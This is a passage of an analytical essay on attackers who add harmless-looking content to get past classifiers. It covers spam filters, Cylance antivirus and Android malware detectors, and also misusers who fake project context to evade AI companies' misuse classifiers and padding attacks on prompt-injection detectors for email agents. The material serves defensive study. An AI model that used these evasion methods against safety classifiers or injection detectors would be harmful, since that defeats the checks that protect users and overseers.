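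Keeping attackers out therefore also burdens honest people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines this social burden as the expected cost of gaining acceptance for someone who deserves it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases the burden. The solution Hardt and colleagues look for has the highest accuracy and also the highest burden. This tradeoff can be less severe when the costs differ between honest users and attackers. A good requirement is one that honest users have already met before they ask, as real developers have when they are asked for project files they needed for their work.

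To apply the theory, an operator also has to know the costs, and Hardt and colleagues assume that Jury knows them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies the case where costs are unknown and differ from person to person, but according to *Oneshot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), most work in the field still assumes that the designer knows exactly how people will respond. AI companies are far from knowing what a misuser would spend on a convincing set of files.

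A rough estimate of the cost function may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and deliberately gave it the wrong cost function. The method still beat a standard classifier once there was even a modest amount of gaming. But they simulated the gaming, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would have behaved.

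Hardt and colleagues also reject secrecy as a lasting solution, because a classifier's rules can leak and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. They accept that good performance may sometimes require secrecy. An operator that relies on it should at least know how badly the classifier would perform if the rules became known.

### If most misusers are careless

The example of the 10,000 requests assumes that nearly all attackers adapt, but most misusers may be careless. Even government-backed hackers make elementary mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. If most of the 200 misusers are this careless, the classifier should keep catching them.

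Let a be the share of misusers who adapt by always attaching files. If the rest behave as before, the classifier catches 180 × (1 − a) misuses.

| Share who adapt | Misuses caught | Misuses missed | False alarms per misuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 11 |
| 10% | 162 | 38 | 12 |
| 25% | 135 | 65 | 15 |
| 50% | 90 | 110 | 22 |
| 78% | 40 | 160 | 49 |
| 94% | 10 | 190 | 196 |

The loss grows linearly with the share of misusers who adapt. Until about 78% of them adapt, missing files are still evidence of misuse, and beyond that they are evidence of honest use. If only a tenth adapt, the classifier works nearly as well as before, and 7,840 honest users avoid a flag they would get if the operator blocked every such request. On these figures, the sceptic has a good case for keeping the rule.

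Nobody knows the real share, and the Iranian group shows how hard it is to estimate. The hackers were careless enough to give away their encryption key, but they still adapted when Gemini refused them, by pretending to be students working on a university project or a paper.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 84% of them had used Claude for techniques that help attackers avoid detection. Most of these people evidently wanted to avoid being caught by their victims' security systems, but that doesn't show that they would fake context for an AI company's classifier. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch, including any who escaped detection by faking context.

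Counting misusers also treats them all as equally dangerous. Suppose that ten of the 200 can each do 100 times as much harm as any of the others. Total potential harm is then 190 + 1,000 = 1,190 units. Before anyone adapts, the classifier catches 90% of both groups and prevents 90% of the harm. If only the ten adapt, it still catches 171 misuses instead of 180, but the share of harm it prevents drops to 171 / 1,190, or 14%. In general, when the adapters account for a share h of the potential harm, the classifier prevents

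0.9 × (1 − h)

of the total. An operator that measures recall by counting requests would see a fall from 90% to about 86% and might take it for noise.

The figure of 100 is invented, but some attackers clearly do far more damage than others. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report broke into a single software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

Attackers can be dangerous without being technically skilled. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the score's other components (r = 0.28). Anthropic reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase.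 AI is supplying expertise that attackers used to need themselves. The risk from faked context depends on whether the attackers who can do the most harm are also the ones who adapt, and faking a set of project files takes more determination than technical skill.

Skill matters more for finding a way past the classifier than for reusing one, because others can copy a method once someone has found it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has one axis for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and another for how much effort and expertise it takes to turn it into a working attack. A technique that is already public gets the highest score on the first axis, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. In the example, if half of the 190 ordinary misusers copy the ten who adapted, the classifier catches about 86 misuses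 instead of 171. Criminals already sell AI tools to people with little technical ability, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, so a method that works could reach careless misusers as part of a product.

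## Spam filters and added legitimate words

By 2003 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words, so researchers have had more than twenty years to study what happens when attackers add harmless-looking context. The filters of that period are also simple enough to work through by hand.

A word-based filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and a message contains two suspicious words, with weights of 1.0 and 1.5. The spammer knows two innocent words with weights of −1.0 each.

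| Message | Sum | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 + 1.5 | 2.5 | Flagged |
| One innocent word added | 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 | 1.5 | Flagged |
| Two innocent words added | 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 | 0.5 | Delivered |

The suspicious words still count in full, but the innocent ones outweigh them.

A naive Bayes filter, like the one Dalvi and colleagues started with, weights each word by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, a word with a weight of −1.0 is about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and adding two such words divides the odds of spam by more than seven. The filter ignores word order, so the added words don't have to make sense.

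If the operator raises the threshold to 2.0 to protect more legitimate mail, adding one innocent word is enough to get the message through.

### Guessing good words and testing them

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, better known today as logistic regression. Both score a message by adding up the weights of its words. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

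Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, although some of it reflects volunteers' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade, as expected with a higher threshold. At the 10% setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

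In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words look innocent without feedback from the filter. Lowd and Meek tried random dictionary words, then the most common words in four collections of ordinary English, and finally words much more common in those collections than in spam. The last method needs only public text and a sample of spam, which is easy to get.

In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to see which ones the filter blocks. One version stops once it has found enough words that help spam get past the filter, and a slower version looks for the words that help most.

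The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from the filters' weights. The ranges cover the four collections of text.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number is enough | No number is enough | None |
| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | None |
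| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 | None |
| First helpful words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Most helpful words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Random words failed because so much spam already contained them that an obscure dictionary word had become a mild sign of spam. On average, each random word raised the naive Bayes score by about 0.8% of the distance between the typical blocked message and the threshold, so adding more moved the message further from getting through. Common English words did a little better, but spam is also written in English, so most of these words are weak evidence either way.

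Adding selected words to spam works because a few words are far more common in legitimate mail than in spam, and a spammer who can find them needs to add only those. The most effective words against a naive Bayes filter each lowered the score by about 0.034.

Lowd and Meek report that in passive attacks, adding 150 words or fewer gets half the blocked spam past either filter, provided the spammer takes the words from the right collection of text. The best collection depends on the filter, and a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which to use. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes (112 words) but the worst against maximum entropy (735). Old posts from Usenet, an early discussion network, gave the worst list against naive Bayes (257) and the best against maximum entropy (149).

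The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but much easier to beat once the spammer could test words. It gave some features very large negative weights, so adding nine words could be as effective as adding 29. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights, which forced spammers to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

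### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. They padded spam with words from a list of 1,000 that their active attacks had found, stopping as soon as a message got through. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the version of the attack, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. They then added 5,000 messages, including the padded spam, to the training data, gave these messages extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on 5,000 others. Both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, and in most cases slightly more.

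The spam in the second test used the same list of words, so this impressive recovery shows only that a filter can recover from an attack it has already seen. A spammer would then look for new words, and Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can search. Retraining also needs correct labels, which Hotmail could get from recipients who saw the spam in their inboxes.

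Retraining may make a filter flag more legitimate mail, because honest senders use the same innocent words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Lowd and Meek's retraining results cover only how much spam the filters blocked, so they don't show how much more legitimate mail the retrained filters would have flagged at Hotmail.

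Spammers may never have tried to cause such false positives on purpose. In *interesting paper*, a post to a mailing list for users of the SpamBayes filter, Mason (2008) wrote that he had not seen them do it. But false positives could arise anyway, since any spammer who pads messages to get them delivered also puts legitimate words into the spam that filters learn from.

### Did padding matter in practice?

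Companies disagreed at the time about whether added words could defeat Bayesian filters, and Graham-Cumming noticed that each company's opinion matched the kind of filter it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds, said the trick could work. Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, but he had test results. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the padded copies got through.

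In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. A filter called CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, did much worse. With 100 random dictionary words added, it marked nearly all the messages as unsure, and with 100 common English words, it marked 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate. Training SpamBayes on the original spam message only reduced that number to 735.

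Random words also worked if there were enough of them. With 400 added, SpamBayes accepted 858 of the messages. This conflicts with Lowd and Meek's findings and Graham-Cumming's test. Wittel and Wu suggest that the filters' training data or scoring methods may explain the difference.

SpamBayes' developers were suspicious of the test. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the spam and the legitimate mail came from different collections, that the test message had almost no headers (the technical lines that record a message's sender and route), and that Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list of common ones. According to conference notes on a wiki hosted by Apache (2004), one of the two researchers explained that they left out the headers because headers from separate collections would have revealed which messages were spam. But real filters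 rely heavily on headers, so the test removed some of their best evidence.

Meyer then repeated the experiment, first with public mail and then with his own. The table shows how many of each 1,000 padded messages SpamBayes accepted as legitimate.

| Common words added | Wittel and Wu | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
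| 400 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

Using his own mail, he trained SpamBayes in three ways and tested it on 21,000 padded messages. It didn't accept any of them as legitimate, but in the worst case the padding moved about 90% of them from spam to unsure, which the user then has to sort.

This result comes from only one person's mail, but it has a good explanation. A filter trained on your own mail learns your friends' names and the vocabulary of your job, which a stranger can't easily guess. In Delio's *Random Acts of Spamness* (2004), Anthony Baxter, another SpamBayes developer, said that his legitimate mail was full of computer terms, while a friend's was about 1960s Corvettes, so the words that would get spam past his filter would not work on his friend's.

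Personal filters are also hard to attack actively. In 2004 Graham-Cumming found words that would get spam past one user's filter, but only after sending that user 10,000 messages containing remote images, which reveal when someone opens a message. Blocking remote images stops this attack. In 2006 he concluded that such attacks were real but "either impractical or defeatable".

That seems right for personal filters, but it is too optimistic for shared ones. Lowd and Meek trained a single filter for all Hotmail users because each volunteer had labelled too few messages for a personal one. A spammer can test a shared filter by opening an account, sending it messages and checking which ones reach the inbox. The operator can't hide these results without also hiding mail from its users, and words that get spam past the filter in one account will work in the others.

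Graham-Cumming's *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004) analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found that hidden innocent words remained a favourite trick throughout. But the share of spam with no tricks was growing, and he thought some spammers had realized that tricks made their messages easier to spot. Steve Linford of the anti-spam group Spamhaus also told Delio that the mere presence of random text made spam recognizable.

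The technique is still common. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, reports that hidden text is far more frequent in malicious mail than in legitimate mail. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counted more than a million phishing messages with hidden harmless text between April and July. Both companies sell email security, and Barracuda's figure covers only messages it detected, so it can't show how often padding works. Still, attackers would probably have dropped the technique if it had never worked in over twenty years.

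### Padding against newer detectors

Later research suggests that this weakness persisted after the filters of 2005. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews one study in which adding or substituting words made older kinds of filter perform much worse, while disguising the spam words had little effect.

Filters built on language models may also be vulnerable, but the evidence is inconclusive. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to detect spam, then tested them on spam with innocent words added. They chose the words using a simple word-based filter. The fully trained models missed between 1% and 3% of spam without the added words, all of it when the words were at the beginning of a message, and between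 2% and 10% when the words were at the end.

But these filters read only the first 32 tokens of a message, roughly a sentence or two. Padding at the beginning would have pushed much of the spam past that limit, and padding at the end would often have fallen past it. The experiment therefore can't show how far the filters treated the added words as evidence that a message was legitimate, and how far the words just kept the filters from reading the spam.

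*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison with 2005. An email agent is an AI assistant that reads a user's mail and can act on it, for instance by sending replies. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, hoping the assistant will follow them. The study's detector computes a single risk score using a linear formula that combines word-based scores with several other signals, including whether the email asks for an action the user didn't request.

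Hashmi and colleagues padded the attacks in three ways. Adding random harmless emails did not reduce recall. Adding the harmless emails that the detector rated least risky had a modest effect. Repeating the individual words with the most negative weights reduced recall at a threshold they had chosen to keep false alarms low. They give no figures for these tests, so it is unclear how serious the last attack was.

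The pattern is similar to that of 2005. Ordinary emails and random sets of words contain few words with strongly negative weights. Emails with very low risk scores contain more of them, but also neutral text. A list of only the words with the most negative weights lowers the score most for its length.

Hashmi and colleagues gave their attacker the model's weights, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer found good words using only the filter's yes/no answers. In their companion paper on query attacks, Lowd and Meek also proved that such answers are enough to evade any linear filter based on the presence or absence of words. The attack makes at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially. The proof doesn't directly cover the 2026 detector, which uses more complicated features, but keeping that detector's weights secret still might not prevent the attack.

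Random padding may also work better against detectors that don't simply add up words. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors based on language models and found that putting an injection inside harmless text lowered the detectors' scores or failed to raise them.

### What attackers need to know and spend

The argument in the previous section depends on attackers being able to find out or guess which context helps. Research on spam suggests that this is easy when everyone uses the same filter. Using only public text to choose words, an attacker could get half the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's filters by adding a few hundred words. Testing words against the filter reduced the number needed from at least 112 to 29 for naive Bayes, and from at least 149 to 9 for maximum entropy. Knowledge of the filter therefore mostly let attackers add fewer words, and adding words takes little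 effort.

The assumption is much weaker when reassuring words differ from person to person and the attacker gets no feedback from the filter. Meyer's filter held up because the spammer would have needed to know what was in Meyer's mail. Randomly chosen words also did badly in most of these tests, so an attacker needs at least a rough idea of what legitimate messages look like.

The cost of an attack lies mainly in finding the words, and a spammer has to pay it only once for each list. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages are a reasonable price for getting 10 million past a filter, whereas even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Roughly,

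cost per message = cost of finding the list / messages sent before the list stops working.

This explains why retraining can help even though it never stops spammers permanently. If a word list takes 62,000 test messages to find and works for 10 million, the spammer sends about one test for every 160 real messages. If the operator retrains after 100,000 messages, the spammer needs more than one test for every two real messages. Other defences target the added words. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores the segments of a message separately.

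Baxter pointed out that padding can also put readers off, since people won't read a sales pitch buried in too much garbage. Spammers can hide the extra text from the reader, but hidden text is itself suspicious, and a filter that looks only at what the reader sees will ignore it. Visible padding has to be plausible, which used to take some effort. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that spammers could search the web for paragraphs with many good words or use a language model to write sentences around them. According to Barracuda, attackers now use AI to produce endless normal-sounding paragraphs at no cost, with different text in every message.

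## Malware detectors and added harmless code

Padding suits malware even better than it suits spam. People may stop reading a spam message full of unrelated paragraphs, but users don't read a compiled program before running it. The computer also skips code that nothing calls, so a malware author can copy in large parts of a harmless weather app without changing what the malware does.

Many detectors can't identify added code that never runs. They use static analysis, which examines a file without running it, because this takes little enough computing power to do for every file. For an Android app, the detector typically lists the permissions the app requests, the system functions its code refers to and the web addresses it contains. As Herzog and colleagues point out, these lists can leave out which piece of code calls which. The detector then counts code that never runs in the same way as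 code that steals text messages.

The detector usually records each feature as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. An additive attack turns some of the zeros into ones.

A few harmless additions can be enough to hide malware from a detector. Windows programs list the system functions they may call, which are known as imports. In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), adding 20 imports typical of harmless software cut a detector's recall from 87.5% to 30%. Detectors that watch a program run can also be evaded. The attack in *Tarallo* (2025) did so in up to 99% of cases while the malware kept working.

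Similar attacks have worked on other kinds of file. Herzog and colleagues recall that researchers got phishing pages past the classifier then built into Chrome by adding content, and cut a PDF detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33% in the same way.

### Cylance and the video game

The clearest commercial example is CylancePROTECT, antivirus software from the BlackBerry-owned company Cylance that relied on a neural network to judge files. On July 18, 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which reported that adding text from a popular video game to malware made the product rate the malware as harmless.

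Cylance's scale ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, the added text raised one well-known hacking tool's score from −852 to +999. The researchers also ran modified files on computers protected by Cylance, which didn't block them.

Skylight Cyber then tried the ten leading malware samples of May 2019, and all ten got past Cylance's antivirus. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that over 83% of another 384 malicious files also got through. Skylight Cyber raised that rate to 88.54% by adding more of the same text.

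The CERT Coordination Center published a public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), on August 1. It put the reported success rate at about 85% and added that Cylance had found 50% in its own tests. The figures may differ because the tests used different malware. Even at 50%, an attacker with a handful of malicious programs could expect some to get through, and the CERT Coordination Center concluded that the effort would be low "either way". Using the weakness took almost no skill once skilled analysis of the product had revealed it.

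BlackBerry (2019) denied the researchers' claim that this was a "universal bypass". The company said the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product had other protections, including controls on memory and scripts, but they evidently didn't stop the modified files that the researchers ran.

The researchers published before a patch existed, and Cylance began sending one out three days later. The patch added tampering checks to the program that extracts features from a file, enabled the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

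The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to find them. It inferred this from other neural networks, such as those that recognize faces, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether files were equally easy to manipulate.

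In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported a test by SE Labs, an outside firm BlackBerry had asked to check the fix. SE Labs modified common malware using the researchers' technique and some others, and the updated product caught every version. BlackBerry didn't say how many files SE Labs tested. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it hadn't been able to check the business edition. The two reports can both be true, since SE Labs tested the business edition.

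### How a correction could become the weakness

We know part of the reason antivirus software would treat text from a video game as such strong evidence that a file is harmless, but the rest is guesswork.

Skylight Cyber found that the product had an exception list as well as the neural network. The list had a few dozen entries, one of them named after the game, and could override the network's verdict. The researchers say they "can only speculate" about why the list existed, but they suspect that the network had misjudged certain programs and Cylance's engineers needed a quick fix. SC Media writes that the exception was "perhaps" meant to prevent false positives. The researchers also guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to classify the game correctly, which would have biased it towards the game's text. BlackBerry's two posts mention neither the game nor the list.

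If the guess is right, the correction could go too far. In a made-up classifier with a threshold of 1.0, where high scores mean harm as in the earlier sections, the game scores 3.0 because it shares some traits with malware. To stop the false alarm, training has to give the game's own text a total weight below −2.0. A weight of −10 would also work, and training may do little to prevent it, because no malware in the training data contains that text.

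| | Score without the text | With a weight of −2.1 | With a weight of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game | 3.0 | 0.9, not flagged | −7.0, not flagged |
| Malware with the text added | 6.0 | 3.9, flagged | −4.0, not flagged |

Both corrections look equally good until someone adds the text to malware. Testing on ordinary files would not reveal the difference.

In its September update, however, Skylight Cyber wrote that many other games worked just as well, although it named only one more that it had tried. An exception for a single game can't explain that. The network may have learned to treat text typical of games as a sign that a file is harmless, because malware rarely contains it. If so, the exception list only helped the researchers find the weakness, which came from evidence that had been reliable in the training data and not from a special correction.

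The exception list was harder to abuse than the network. The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the listed programs but gave up, because a file had to closely match a listed program on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. The network counted the game's text in a file's favor wherever the text appeared. Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* reports that the researchers saw the fatal flaw as the lack of a second check by other methods, not directly the exceptions. An operator that wants to clear a particular harmless program is therefore probably safer recognizing the whole program than favoring every file that contains parts of it.

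### Five attackers and 224,965 apps

The Cylance case concerns one product and one weakness. Herzog and colleagues tested additive attacks much more broadly, using 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. About a tenth were labeled malware, meaning at least two antivirus products had flagged them. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated the detectors every month, and attacked them over 30 months from July 2022.

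Each attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table shows the average share of previously detected malware that got through after this change, across thirteen detectors that let harmless features lower the score.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attacker chooses code | Mean evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Nothing about the detector | At random | 62.3% |
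| Informed random | Which features the detector uses | At random from code that changes those features | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | Features and scores | By a guided search | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | Features and scores | At random, keeping only what lowers the score | 89.5% |
| APG | Everything | By picking whatever lowers the score most | 96.4% |

Attackers generally do better when they know more about a detector, but a poor strategy can waste that knowledge. The AdvDroidZero attack did worse than choosing at random from the same pool of useful code, even though it had access to the detector's scores.

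The blind attacker's success is the most worrying result, because keeping a detector secret would not prevent it. The attacker knows nothing about the detector but does know what legitimate apps contain, which anyone can learn by downloading some. Because the added code comes from real harmless apps, the result does not necessarily contradict Lowd and Meek's finding that random words from a dictionary never get spam through. A closer comparison would be a spammer who pads messages with passages from real business letters.

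The detectors included in these averages differed widely. Blind additions got 97.6% of malware past a detector called HCC, but only 12.2% past RAMDA, which was designed to resist such attacks. The attacker with full knowledge got 64.4% past RAMDA and at least 95.7% past every other detector in the average. RAMDA also flags apps whose features its model cannot reproduce well, which is a sign that they are unusual. This may be why adding random code did so little. On ordinary apps, RAMDA was about as accurate as several detectors that were much easier to evade.

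### Do the padded apps still work?

Herzog and colleagues calculated the detector's scores from stored records of how each piece of code changes an app's features, rather than building and running the padded apps. This is an important limitation, because the rates show only how detectors would respond if attackers could really make the additions.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that this is harder than earlier researchers had assumed. The researchers tried to alter 100 malicious apps with the original 2020 software for APG, the full-knowledge attack. It could build only four altered apps against one detector and none against another. After repairs it built all of them, but only 32 of the 50 apps compared in detail behaved as they had before (the paper's text gives 38). With AdvDroidZero, 28 of 50 still behaved the same.

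If only 32 in 50 of the padded apps worked, an evasion rate of 96.4% would fall to about 62%. This estimate is rough because the apps were different and 100 additions might break more of them. But attackers can test their malware privately before releasing it, and try other additions if it fails. Scano and colleagues kept 46 of 50 apps working with a more careful method that hides some features as well as adding others. This suggests that better tools will avoid many of the failures.

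In principle, the harmful part of a program still works after harmless code is added, but the published evasion rates overstate what attackers could do with the older tools.

### Practising on a stand-in

An attacker without full knowledge of the detector can still do much better than chance. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained a program against a stand-in detector that had been trained on different apps from the real one. The program learned by trial and error which code to add and when to test the result. It then attacked the real detector, which gave only yes/no answers and allowed at most 20 tries per app.

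When the stand-in was the same type of detector as the target and used the same features, 96.6% of the malware got through, after an average of 3.6 tries. Across all 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target, including many in which the two were quite different, 78.8% got through, after an average of 7.4 tries. When the added code was chosen at random, 59.4% got through. These evasion rates are also based on calculated effects, and the test included only malware that every detector had originally caught.

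A watchful operator might notice the thousands of test messages that Lowd and Meek's spammer needed to find a good list of words, but is much less likely to notice four versions of one app. The attacker still needs a lot of trial and error, but does it on the stand-in, where the operator can't see it.

The attacker also gained more from learning how to evade detection than from reusing files that had worked. When the researchers sent the real detector apps that had fooled the stand-in, only 43.3% got through. An operator who blocks known evasive files would therefore stop some copying, but the attacker would still know how to evade the detector.

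Detectors also become easier to evade as they age. The attack worked for 70.0% of malware from the same year as the detector's training data, 78.7% from the next year and 95.4% from three years later. Newer malware is less like the detector's training examples, so there is probably less evidence of harm for the added code to outweigh.

### Cancellation and accumulation

In a simple word-based filter, each feature has one weight, and negative weights offset positive ones. Neural networks are more complicated, but Herzog and colleagues show that many of them begin with the same kind of sum. They illustrate this with DeepDrebin, a detector whose first layer has 200 channels. Each feature s has a weight for each channel j, and the channel adds up the weights of all the features that are present:

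h_j = max(0, b_j + Σ w_sj), summed over the features s in the app.

Here b_j is a constant that the network learns. If the total is below zero, the channel is off and outputs zero. The later layers turn the 200 outputs into a score. We can call the channels that mostly raise the score harmful channels, and those that mostly lower it harmless channels.

When a malware detector sums the evidence in each channel, an attacker can exploit the totals in two ways. Cancellation means adding code with negative weights for a harmful channel to lower its total. If the total reaches zero, the later layers receive no sign that the channel ever contained evidence of harm. Accumulation means raising the totals of the harmless channels until they outweigh those of the harmful ones, which may stay the same.

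Suppose a made-up detector has one harmful channel and one harmless channel. Its score is the harmful channel's value minus the harmless channel's value, and it flags anything that scores 1.0 or more.

| | Harmful channel | Harmless channel | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Flagged |
| After cancellation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not flagged |
| After accumulation | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | Not flagged |

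The attacker can add many slightly reassuring pieces of code instead of one very reassuring piece. Twelve features that each add 0.1 to the harmless channel have the same effect as one that adds 1.2, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the total.

Both cancellation and accumulation appeared in the experiments. When the attacker with full knowledge padded malware to evade DeepDrebin, the share of harmful channels that were active fell from 28% to 13%, the share of harmless channels that were active rose from 18% to 29%, and all 109 malicious apps evaded detection. Accumulation can also be enough without cancellation. Against another detector, TIF, the active share of harmful channels rose slightly, from 46% to 48%, but the active share of harmless channels rose from 38% to 51%, and all 128 apps evaded detection.

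The researchers confirmed this with a network in which additions could not lower any channel. The attacker with full knowledge still got 96.5% of malware past it by raising the harmless channels. To stop accumulation as well, they built MalSets, a detector whose score cannot fall when someone adds features.

These mechanisms don't explain every failure. Detectors based on decision trees check features one at a time instead of summing them in channels, but the same attacker got all of the malware past the three ordinary tree-based detectors in the study. Any detector can have this weakness if the presence of a harmless feature can lower its score.

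### Retraining on attacked malware

As with spam filters, the usual reply is that detectors can retrain on the attacks that got past them.

Retraining on new apps as they appear is not enough to prevent evasion. McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, none of which an attacker had altered. The updates helped the detectors keep up with changes in ordinary malware, but reduced evasion by an attacker with full knowledge only from 99.9% to 98.2%.

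Herzog and colleagues tested detectors whose training data included the attacker's modified malware. From January 2022, the attacker padded every malicious app with harmless code, and the padded versions replaced the originals in the monthly training updates. The attacker knew everything about each updated detector and could choose new additions for it.

The table gives evasion rates with and without this feedback, along with F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A detector that catches no malware has an F1 of 0.

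| Detector | Evasion without attacked malware in training | Evasion with it | F1 with no attacker | F1 under attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| RAMDA | 64.4% | 36.2% | 36.3 | 25.2 |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| TIF | 100% | 96.7% | 39.6 | 1.9 |
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |

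DRMD recovered most of its accuracy, while TIF and Drebin recovered almost none. Drebin probably failed because it gives each feature a single weight, so it can't treat a harmless feature as reassuring in a benign app and as suspicious in malware padded with harmless code. The other detectors differ in several ways, and the results don't show which difference made DRMD so much better at learning from attacks, so an operator would have to test its own detector.

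Retraining also depends on finding the malware that got through. In these experiments, analysts labelled the 400 apps the detector was least sure about each month. An attacker can try to keep an app out of that group by adding more code than necessary, until the detector is confident the app is harmless. When attackers did this, evasion of HCC rose from 82.9% to 90.9%, although evasion of DRMD fell to 20.7%.

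Companies can also attack their own detectors before anyone else does. In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues padded malware until it evaded a detector, then added the successful versions to the training data and retrained the detector. Afterwards, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, or 16.3% with a method that the training had not used. The results depended heavily on which attack was used in training. After 15 rounds with APG instead, the researchers' own attack still succeeded 62.4% of the time.

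This hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8, with one detector dropping from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, however, it raised the average slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because training on the padded versions helped the detectors handle a wider range of malware. The early loss in accuracy is small for a company that would otherwise leave its detector unchanged for years.

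The best results came from adding newly attacked malware to every monthly update. Evasion then stayed at 0.6% over three years, and accuracy on ordinary apps was almost as good as with normal updates. But the attackers in this test never changed the strategies they had learned at the start, while the detectors kept learning. Dalvi and colleagues' classifier did similarly well against the kind of opponent it was designed for.

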